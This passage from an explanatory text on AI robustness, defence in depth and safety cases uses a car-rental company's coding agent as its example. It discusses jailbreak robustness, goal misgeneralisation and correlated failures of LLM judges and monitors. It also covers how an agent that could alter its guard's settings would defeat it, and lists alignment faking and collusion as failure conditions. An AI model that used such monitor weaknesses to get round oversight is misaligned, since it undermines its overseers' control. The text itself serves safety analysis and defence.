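| 3 | Damaged | −1.0 | Undamaged | Yes | No |
| 4 | Undamaged | −0.3 | Undamaged | No | No |

The classifier labels 75% of the photographs correctly and is stable on 75%, but its robust accuracy is only 50%, because only half the photographs meet both conditions. A supplier who reported the share of certified photographs would count the scraped door as a success, even though the classifier labels it incorrectly.

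Robust accuracy can mislead as well. If nine in ten returned cars are undamaged, a program that labels every car undamaged has a robust accuracy of 90% at any distance but never finds damage. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the measure of performance must suit the purpose. A shop looking for shoplifters may accept false alarms if it catches most thieves, whereas a filter that selects videos for children should reject some harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through. They want anyone who claims robustness to specify what is supposed to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what").

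### Accuracy when the data changes

Inputs can also differ from a model's training data without anyone having tampered with them, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Mohseni and colleagues start from a model's generalisation error, the probability that it mislabels an example from a given population, or Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*]. They define *distributional error* as the increase in that probability when the examples come from a population unlike the one the model was trained on. A model is robust in this sense if the increase is small.

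The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter and cheap microphones are difficult conditions within the system's intended domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of speakers also matters. Suppose the system recognises 90% of men's words and 96% of women's, and developers expected equal numbers of each, for an average of 93%. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, the average falls to 91.2%, even though accuracy is no lower for any individual speaker. Whether this is a failure of robustness depends on whether the promised accuracy was an average or a minimum for each speaker.

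This meaning is fairly close to the engineering one, because nobody can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers. But right answers for new conditions take a lot of work to collect. The ISO draft also allows *metamorphic* tests, which compare a system's outputs before and after a change to the input. For example, testers might swap neighbouring letters in a text and check that the output stays the same. These tests are easy to run because they don't require right answers, but for the same reason they cannot detect an output that was already wrong before the change.

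### Refusal as a stand-in for correct service

A chatbot's reply rarely has one right answer, so researchers need another way to judge whether a language model is robust. In most jailbreaking studies, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, safety means refusing to comply with harmful prompts. A robust model keeps refusing when attackers rephrase a request, encode it or add text to it, and researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate.

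Refusal is comparatively easy to recognise, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, like the program that labels every car undamaged. Ganguli and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in 2022, when the models that were hardest to get harmful answers from were often evasive.

Suppose testers of the rental company's coding agent list "delete everything you hold on this customer" as a harmful request. The agent gets credit for refusing every wording of it. But if a customer has a legal right to have the records erased, correct service is to check who is asking and then delete them. The list also leaves out harmless requests, so an agent that wiped the storage volume whenever staff asked it to merge two accounts could still get a perfect score.

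Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a precise definition can still be useless, such as one that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Refusal is a far better criterion. When someone asks for help making a nerve agent, refusing is the correct service, and a model that can be persuaded to comply has a serious fault. Refusal works less well as a criterion for requests that are harmful only in some circumstances, which include most of what a database agent is asked to do.

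### Robust pursuit of the wrong goal

The coding agent might have learned in training to delete any record that fails a check. Suppose testers reword its instructions, add spelling mistakes and rename the tables, and it still deletes the failing records every time. Its behaviour is stable, and so is its performance if the testers score it by whether the database passes its checks afterwards. They will notice the problem only if somebody has specified that genuine customer records must survive. If typing errors in a request stopped the agent from deleting failing records, it would be less robust but also less dangerous.

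Alignment researchers study a closely related problem called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in conditions unlike its training but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Langosco and colleagues' 2022 distinction between this and capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent can no longer competently pursue its aims. The two can overlap, since an agent that misjudges which targets it can reach may fail to reach a good one or choose a bad one. Ordinary robustness tests are much better at detecting lost competence than unintended goals, because an incompetent agent produces obviously bad results.

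Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how such goals form in small agents that navigate mazes. In the simplest case, each training maze contained one object, such as a red cross. The agent gained a point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. An agent that always reaches the red cross might have learned to seek red crosses, crosses of any colour or anything red, and would earn the same training rewards in each case.

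Brown and Young then placed 108 trained agents in mazes that contained two objects, trying each of 276 pairs 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that were new to the agents. The agents mostly chose consistently, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. An evaluator who checked only that agents reached an object in time might call this agent robust, even if the developer had wanted it to collect red objects.

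Most of the agents also had a second stage of training with a different goal. They still valued the features they had learned to value in the first stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

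This matters because developers of frontier models also train in stages, and use some of the later stages to shape a model's values. If early goals persist in those models too, good behaviour on the later training tasks would not show that the earlier goals had gone. The maze experiments cannot establish how often this happens in language models, which are much larger and train on text. But they give evidence against the assumption that an agent in unfamiliar conditions will either stop acting competently or follow its most recent instructions. Brown and Young also had some success in predicting the agents' preferences from their training history, so the problem may be easier to solve than it looks.

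*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that makes goal misgeneralization less likely. It selects training situations in which the agent's *regret* is high, meaning that its reward falls far short of the best one available. An agent that has learned to seek anything red will have high regret in a maze where it goes to a red ring instead of the red cross, so the method will train it on more mazes of that kind. Selecting the situations in which the agent scores worst is less reliable, because even an ideal agent would score badly in some situations. The regret method still requires developers to specify a reward that represents the true goal.

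### What the standards and the EU AI Act require

The British edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the general international vocabulary for AI, lists robustness under trustworthiness, next to reliability and resilience (BSI, 2022). *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), which cites a draft of the vocabulary, defines robustness as the ability of an AI system "to maintain its level of performance under ...", and calls this definition widely accepted. ISO (2021) had used the same words in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the first part of its series on the robustness of neural networks.

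No system could meet that definition literally, because any machine would fail in some circumstances. The word "performance" is also ambiguous. As the software-quality website arc42 explains, software engineers typically use it for speed and efficiency, and ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, refers to "functional correctness" instead. If that is what performance means, the definition is close to the IEEE one, with the important difference that a system can count as robust while maintaining a low level of correctness.

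The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, concerns mathematical proof. ISO (2023) defines *stability* there as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. This is the narrow meaning of robustness, and it does not require the output to be correct. However, one of the standard's examples starts with an image that the network has correctly classified as a car, then tests whether the network still gives that label after any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

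The third part is the draft with the German speech recogniser, on which ISO closed voting in April 2026. It would require developers to document the intended domain and the changes they are testing, and to set a threshold in advance. For one of its methods, a system counts as robust in a given respect if its performance drops by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a system that fell from 60% to 58% would pass and one that fell from 95% to 88% would not, although the second performs better in both conditions. Developers must also assess performance separately, so the rule is defensible if readers see both results. The draft also allows organisational measures, such as detecting an unusual input and handing control to an operator. Robustness in this sense is much closer to dependability, because the claim then covers a working arrangement that includes people.

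Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in healthcare, education or law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This use of "robustness" is also closer to the dependability meaning than to the narrow one. Tamponi and colleagues call the provisions vague because they contain no measures or acceptable thresholds. The Act leaves those to technical standards, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards for all AI systems can be detailed enough. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise reports that policymakers do not agree on what robustness is, how to measure it or how much is enough.

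Article 15 lists accuracy separately from robustness, so a damage classifier that was consistently wrong should fail on accuracy, however stable it was. An agent with a wrong goal would also fail on accuracy, but only if somebody measured it against the right goal.

### The case for a narrow meaning

Researchers can reply that they needed a narrow meaning to make progress. The 2023 ISO standard explains that the claim that a network keeps its label when one pixel of a given image changes is a mathematical statement, either true or false. Nobody could run a comparable test of correct service under every external fault. The standard also notes that engineers verify local properties, which concern inputs close to one example, more often than global ones because local properties are easier to specify. Two laboratories that use the same fixed distance and the same images can compare their models,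 and each can check whether a new defence helped.

This argument defends the measurement well but the name less convincingly, since "stability" was available and ISO uses it. A precise test still requires judgement. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers both abnormal inputs and equivalent responses to similar inputs, acknowledges that all tools for analysing robustness rely on some human decisions. For the damage classifier, somebody chose 0.1 as the permitted change, and the proof does not show that shade or rain would change a photograph by less than that.

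The narrow sense works best where each input has a clear meaning. In a system that prevents aircraft collisions, engineers can state which input values they expect in service and try to prove a property for all of them. This is much harder for the pixels of an image. "A small distance" is harder still to define for a sentence, because adding the word "not" may reverse an instruction.

Adversarial robustness, even in the narrow sense, remains an unsolved problem in 2026. ISO reported in 2021 that the known defences against adversarial examples worked only to a certain degree, and in 2023 that formal proofs could be hard to scale up. In 2025, Tamponi and colleagues still described a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack. Language models are not reliably robust either, and attacks still succeeded fairly often in 2026 experiments by Feffer and colleagues. Some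 researchers now define robustness more modestly. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it as a model's capacity to keep making reliable predictions under "specified changes in its input data", so anyone claiming robustness has to list those changes.

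## Defence in depth

No method yet makes a language model reliably robust, so AI developers use several safeguards together and call this *defence in depth*. If one safeguard misses a dangerous command, another may catch it. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a guide for regulators from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, traces the idea to the ancient military practice of putting several barriers in an enemy's way. Nuclear engineers added the condition that the layers must work independently, and the value of extra layers depends largely on how independent they are.

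### Five levels in a nuclear plant

The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A typical reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the fuel, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. Engineers protect these barriers with five levels of equipment and procedures, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. The last column of the table suggests rough equivalents for the car-rental company and its coding agent.

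| Level | Purpose | Main means in a nuclear plant | Rough equivalent for the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | An access key that cannot delete storage volumes |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, protection and surveillance systems | A monitor that pauses the agent if it deletes unusually many records |
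| 3 | Control the accidents that engineers designed for | Engineered safety systems, accident procedures | Automatic reversal of a bad deletion |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment, accident management | Restoring the records from separate storage |
| 5 | Limit the harm from radioactive releases | Emergency response outside the plant | Printed booking lists at the rental counters |

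The levels deal with successive stages of an accident, and prevention has priority. An operator is not entitled to run the plant with one level missing just because the others are in place.

In INSAG-10, the IAEA's advisers wrote that a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, should not spread to later levels. They called the independence of the levels "a key element" in achieving this. The agency's 2006 safety principles are firmer: "The independent effectiveness of the different levels of defence is a necessary element". The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still quotes that sentence, but asks for independence as far as is reasonably practicable. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, there may be no independent levels to fall back on, so engineers take extra care over materials, inspections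 and safety margins.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause defeats several protections at once. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so engineers put duplicate equipment in separate places. Separation doesn't help when a mistake in design or maintenance affects every copy, as happened with the two measuring units on Ariane 5. To protect against such mistakes, engineers use *diversity*, which means doing the same job in different ways.

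Independence also makes a plant's safety easier to demonstrate. When there are several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, and parts fail often enough for engineers to estimate the failure rate from experience. Fewer levels, or levels that depend on one another, must each be so reliable that failures are too rare to provide good data.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* likewise includes the phrase "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Specialists in computer security and those who guard nuclear sites against theft and sabotage use the term more loosely for successive layers of protection around something valuable. They may want the layers to differ, but they don't usually make independence part of the definition.

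### One event, several levels

The Fukushima accident of 2011 showed how much defence in depth depends on the independence of its layers. The earthquake cut all six power lines into the site, but the reactors that were running shut down and cooling began. The tsunami then disabled all but one of the emergency alternating-current supplies and nearly all the electrical systems. It also cut the plant off from its means of removing heat, and the instruments eventually failed too.

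The NEA concluded that the first four levels were not independently effective, partly because of the plant's layout and its lack of reliable flood defences. The earthquake and tsunami also weakened the fifth level by damaging facilities for the emergency response outside the plant, and damaged communications can delay information and help.

Regulators kept the concept but wanted better evidence that the levels were independent. For each event that might start an accident, the NEA expects an operator to identify the systems needed at each level and show that they are sufficiently independent of other levels' systems. These systems include shared services, such as ventilation and cooling water, which are easy to forget. The agency accepts that complete independence may be impossible.

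PocketOS had a similar problem on a small scale when one command deleted both its live records and their backups.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose that the rental company has three checks on destructive commands. The agent rereads each command before running it, a second language model reviews it, and a member of staff approves it from a short summary. Each check misses 10% of destructive commands. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

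0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that somebody once gave the live database a name that makes it look like a test copy. The agent, the reviewing model and the staff member all go by the name, so it can mislead all of them at once. Engineers often estimate the effect of such shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. The factor β is the share of each protection's failures that come from a cause which also defeats the others. If each of *n* protections misses a share *p* of dangerous commands, then roughly

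share missed by all = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, β is 0.2 and the result is

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.02 + 0.0005, or about 2%.

With the shared cause, about twenty times as many destructive commands get through as would with independent checks. Without any checks, the company expected to lose its records and backups once every two years. With independent checks, it would expect one such loss in 2,000 years, which is within its limit of one in 1,000 years. With the shared cause, it would expect one in about 100 years.

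A fourth check with the same weakness would barely help, because the first term would still be 2%. Halving β, perhaps by giving the database a clearer name, would cut the total to about 1.1%. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every protection at once, whereas a real cause might defeat only two out of three. It also requires an estimate of β, which nobody can get by counting safeguards.

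### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to achieve independence by having separate people write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and a voting program accepts the majority answer. With three versions, the system should still work when one is wrong, as long as the other two don't make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version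 software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reported this finding.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether versions fail independently. Their result is compatible with several versions being better than one, but it means that engineers can't assume separately written versions fail independently and multiply their failure rates to calculate the benefit.

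Programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody and no common defect exists. Yang cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in the difficulty of cases are enough. For example, suppose that each of the rental company's checks misses 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and that one case in ten is hard. Each check then misses 10% overall, as before. Even if the checks are independent within each group, the share that all three miss is

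0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.017, or 1.7%.

This is close to the 2% from the misleading name. The company could remedy that by correcting the name, but hard cases call for a check that is error-prone on different cases.

N-version programming has become topical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this.

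### The Swiss cheese picture

Many people know defence in depth through the *Swiss cheese model*, associated with James Reason, who studied human error. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The model explains why several imperfect protections can work well together, but people still have to find out whether those protections fail under the same conditions.

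The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a Swiss cheese diagram. Its definition refers to "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", which keeps the nuclear industry's condition that layers be independent. The measures it covers are technical, organisational and societal, and some are applied far from the model, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explained the principle as meaning that if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed, and did not mention independence.

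Bengio and colleagues compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infection although none is fully effective. These measures work in different ways, but they can still fail together, because someone who distrusts health advice may ignore all of it.

One of their examples for AI is a model trained to be safe, with input and output filters and a content monitor. These safeguards are mostly meant to stop the same harmful exchange, whereas INSAG-10's levels also cover what happens after prevention fails. If the filters and the monitor are themselves language models, they may also misclassify the same sentence. The claim that the safeguards are independent therefore needs evidence beyond a list of them.

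OpenAI lists defence in depth among the core principles of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). Some AI researchers explicitly keep the engineers' condition. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that defence in depth is "not simple duplication" and recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or map cannot defeat every layer.

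### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

The subtitle of Dung and Mai's paper is "Independent Safety Mechanisms or Shared Failures?" They selected seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
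- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker models, and developers use the results to train a stronger one.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

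They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Their answers were as follows:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
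| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that in all three, developers first train a model on a great deal of data and then adjust its behaviour, and that all three rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than the number of safeguards suggests.

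Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. The only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. But nobody had yet shown that debate could work as part of training a leading general-purpose model. The table lists few weaknesses for Scientist AI and amplification, but competing companies are unlikely to accept their cost. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects might pursue them.

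Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. The entries in their table are judgements informed by earlier research, and other researchers might choose different techniques or conditions. The table lists amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but elsewhere they write that it may be prone to both. The table also can't be used to set a value for β, because knowing that two techniques share a weakness isn't enough to work out how often they would fail on the same occasion.

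Dung and Mai analysed only training and design methods. They left out monitoring, testing and outside controls, which they expect to be promising additional layers because they work so differently. Their results are therefore a better guide to whether several training methods amount to defence in depth than to the safety of a whole system.

### Measurements in 2026

Yang measured shared failures among checks on actions by AI agents, such as deleting a production database. The test set contained 560 actions that a check should block. One check used 174 fixed rules to detect patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

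The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the actual 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if independent, but they both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, that result requires a β of about 0.46, far more than the one fifth in the rental company's example. Pairing judges from different companies had no clear advantage over pairing judges from the same one. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap came from hard cases and how much from a shared way of reading them.

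The rules and the judge appear to be independent, but Yang does not claim to have shown this, because there were too few data to rule out a moderate connection. On another team's test set, pairs of this kind fell about midway between independence and complete dependence. Nobody adapted attacks to the checks, so the figures apply to mistakes and known kinds of bad action, and a determined opponent might get past the checks more often.

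A check can differ from the others and still not be useful. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they didn't cover well, such as cloud services. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any panel of three judges. A supplier could truthfully report this improvement even though it added nothing to the overall protection.

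Yang also found that five conclusions depended on whether a check that referred an action to a human was counted as catching it. A referral gives no protection if nobody is available to review the action. If the rental company's reviewing model sends every doubtful command to a busy manager, it may look safer in a test than it is in use.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two older language models, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards did not fail independently, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were harder to stop than others. Where the data allowed a comparison, estimates based on testing each safeguard separately overstated how well the combined system worked. The combined system also refused harmless requests more often than those estimates suggested. False alarms add up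 because any one safeguard can cause a refusal.

Other research suggests that AI judges may share more mistakes as they improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Adding a second good judge may therefore help less than people expect, even though a better judge misses less by itself.

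### Why correlated layers still help

None of this makes extra safeguards pointless. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past two safeguards as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares each one misses on the same inputs and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and ρ is 0.21, like the average among the ten judges, 2.9% gets past both. That is nearly three times the 1% that independence would give, but much better than the 10% that gets past one. A second safeguard helps whenever it catches something the first misses.

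This is a good argument for adding safeguards, even if a developer hasn't proved that they fail independently, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. In the earlier example, three checks with a shared weakness still cut the rental company's missed commands from 10% to 2%, but a manager told to expect 0.1% would have accepted twenty times the stated risk.

### Guards outside the model

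Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on simple guards outside the model, which engineers can assure much more strongly than the model itself. A guard for the rental database might be a small program that blocks a deletion if it would remove more than 500 records or if the latest separate backup is more than an hour old. The guard doesn't need to understand the staff's request or the agent's reasons for the deletion, so an ambiguous request can't mislead it as it might mislead two language models. It is also small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

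A guard of this kind differs from the rules in Yang's experiment, which looked for patterns in the wording of an action and so could miss an unfamiliar command that deletes everything. A guard that measures the command's effect, or an access key that can't delete a storage volume, doesn't have to recognise the wording. Yang did not test permissions of this sort, so the 52.9% miss rate is not evidence against them.

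Guards work only where somebody can describe the forbidden result simply. A program can count deleted records, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has merged the accounts of two different customers called Maria Silva. There is also no simple rule for whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. In such cases developers have to depend more on trained models and people, whose mistakes may overlap.

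Even a simple guard can fail from the same cause as the agent. If the agent can change the guard's settings, or writes the record the guard uses to find the backup's age, one wrong action by the agent can make both fail. The company would need to keep the settings under a separate account and have the guard check the backup directly.

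## Assurance and safety cases

Engineers who put a guard in front of a company's database still have to persuade managers, insurers and regulators that the guard works. These people usually know less about the system than the engineers do, and need more than the engineers' word. Engineers call the grounds they offer *assurance*. For safety, they set out those grounds in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. AI researchers took up the safety case in earnest in 2024, and safety engineers have since complained that the researchers left out important parts of it.

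### What counts as a claim

The international vocabulary of assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance is therefore always about a particular claim, and a developer that announces only that it has assured a model has not said which claim people are supposed to be confident in.

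The standard requires a claim to be either true or false and to concern an "unambiguously defined property". A claim may also limit the property's value, the uncertainty, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "The coding agent is safe" doesn't qualify. The car-rental company could instead claim that, over the next year, the agent has at most a one in 1,000 chance of permanently destroying customers' records, as long as trained staff use it to correct or merge up to 500 records outside opening hours. An engineer might add that the company is 95% confident of this.

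Security specialists have a similar scheme, the Common Criteria, which governments use to compare independent evaluations of computer products. The 2022 edition, *CC:2022*, separates functional requirements, such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords, from assurance requirements, which concern the work that justifies confidence in those functions. ISO/IEC, which publishes the scheme as standard 15408, says an evaluation establishes a level of confidence that a product meets these requirements. A product can pass and still be open to an attack that the requirements don't cover.

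Some definitions written for AI keep most of these conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The definition applies throughout the system's life, but only within its defined scope. "Sufficient" is a little weaker than "justified", because it leaves open who has to be satisfied.

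Bloomfield and Rushby found that most of the company and national frameworks they examined considered only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming. They think red teaming, random testing and robustness checks give very low confidence, because nobody understands in detail how the model works.

### A safety case for the coding agent

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the safety case to British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. The safety case suits regulators who set goals and let each operator argue how it has met them, instead of prescribing the same equipment for everyone.

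AI researchers usually cite the definition of a safety case in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, which describes it as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. Engineers often draw these as a diagram, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one diagram format, Goal Structuring Notation.

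A short safety case for the rental company's agent might divide the main claim into four supporting claims. The figures are invented but follow from the earlier estimates.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. Without a guard, the agent would destroy the live records and the backups at most once every two years. | Practice tasks, the log of staff requests, an estimate of how many bad commands would reach the backups |
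| B. A guard outside the agent stops all but one in 500 of the commands that would do this. | 1,500 test commands, all blocked; a review of the guard's code |
| C. The agent can't get round the guard. | The permissions on the agent's access key |
| D. Staff can restore any records that the agent deletes by mistake within the guard's limits. | Hourly backups on separate storage, a successful practice restoration |

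The argument is the reasoning that shows why these four claims are enough. If C is true, every deletion must pass the guard. A and B then give an expected 0.5 × 1/500 = 0.001 disasters a year, or one every 1,000 years. By D, the smaller deletions the guard allows do no permanent damage.

Claim B needs its own argument because 1,500 successful tests don't by themselves establish a failure rate. If the guard missed one command in 500, it would have about a 5% chance (0.998^1500) of blocking 1,500 in a row. The tests therefore support the claim with roughly 95% confidence, provided the test commands resemble the ones the agent would issue in real use.

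ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019) asked only that an assurance case be a reasoned, auditable document that supports its main claim. The 2025 edition also requires the case to be *sound*. Its argument must be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and the premises must be true. Nobody can be certain that a case is sound, since a claim in it might be false without anyone having noticed.

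Engineers start a safety case during design, when they can still change the product if they can't support a claim. If PocketOS had tried to write down claim C, it might have discovered how much its agent's access token allowed. Engineers then keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, therefore distinguishes the safety case from a safety case *report*, which summarises the case at a particular moment, such as the end of a stage of development.

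Upkeep matters a great deal for AI products. The evidence for claim A comes from practice tasks on one version of one model. If the supplier replaces that model, the claim loses much of its support, even though the rental company has changed nothing. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary is of little help because it does not cover the assurance of services that are run and managed continuously, and many companies obtain their AI models as such services.

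### Defeaters

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may overlook its weaknesses. One remedy is to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons for doubting some part of the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is an "unless" clause about unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes.

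*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the agent may have permanently deleted some records last month.
- An *undermining* defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. The practice tasks may have used a tiny database unlike the real one.
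- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim, which may fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

Claim D in the rental company's case has an undercutting defeater. Suppose the agent mistakes two customers with the same name for one person and deletes a genuine account. The guard allows this because only one record is involved and the latest backup is a few minutes old. But the company overwrites its hourly backups after seven days, so if the customer rings three weeks later, no copy of the account exists. An engineer therefore writes beside claim D: "unless nobody notices the mistake until we have overwritten every backup that contains the record".

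The team investigates and finds complaints from customers who took up to 40 days to notice a missing account, so the defeater stands. The main claim has lost its support, although the backups exist and the practice restoration worked.

The company could narrow its claim to cover only large losses, but that wouldn't help the customer on the telephone. It could instead keep one backup from each week for a year. This would remove most of the doubt, but an account that somebody opens on Tuesday and the agent deletes on Thursday might never reach a weekly backup. If the person responsible for the risk accepts the remaining doubt, the company should exclude such accounts from the main claim.

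The defeater is still useful after the team has answered it. If a new manager proposes deleting the weekly copies two years later to save money, they can find the reason for keeping them in the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters central to a stricter form of assurance case. According to their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), existing cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the supporting claims together guarantee the claim above them. They also ask that a finished judgement be *indefeasible*, meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change it. This condition is demanding, but whether a judgement meets it depends on what the people applying it can imagine.

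Under Assurance 2.0, engineers also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their confidence in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose code reviewers approve 95% of sound guards but also 60% of flawed ones, and the rental company's guard was equally likely to be sound or flawed before the review. Their approval raises the chance that the guard is sound from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. A safety case that just lists "code review: passed" doesn't show how small this increase is.

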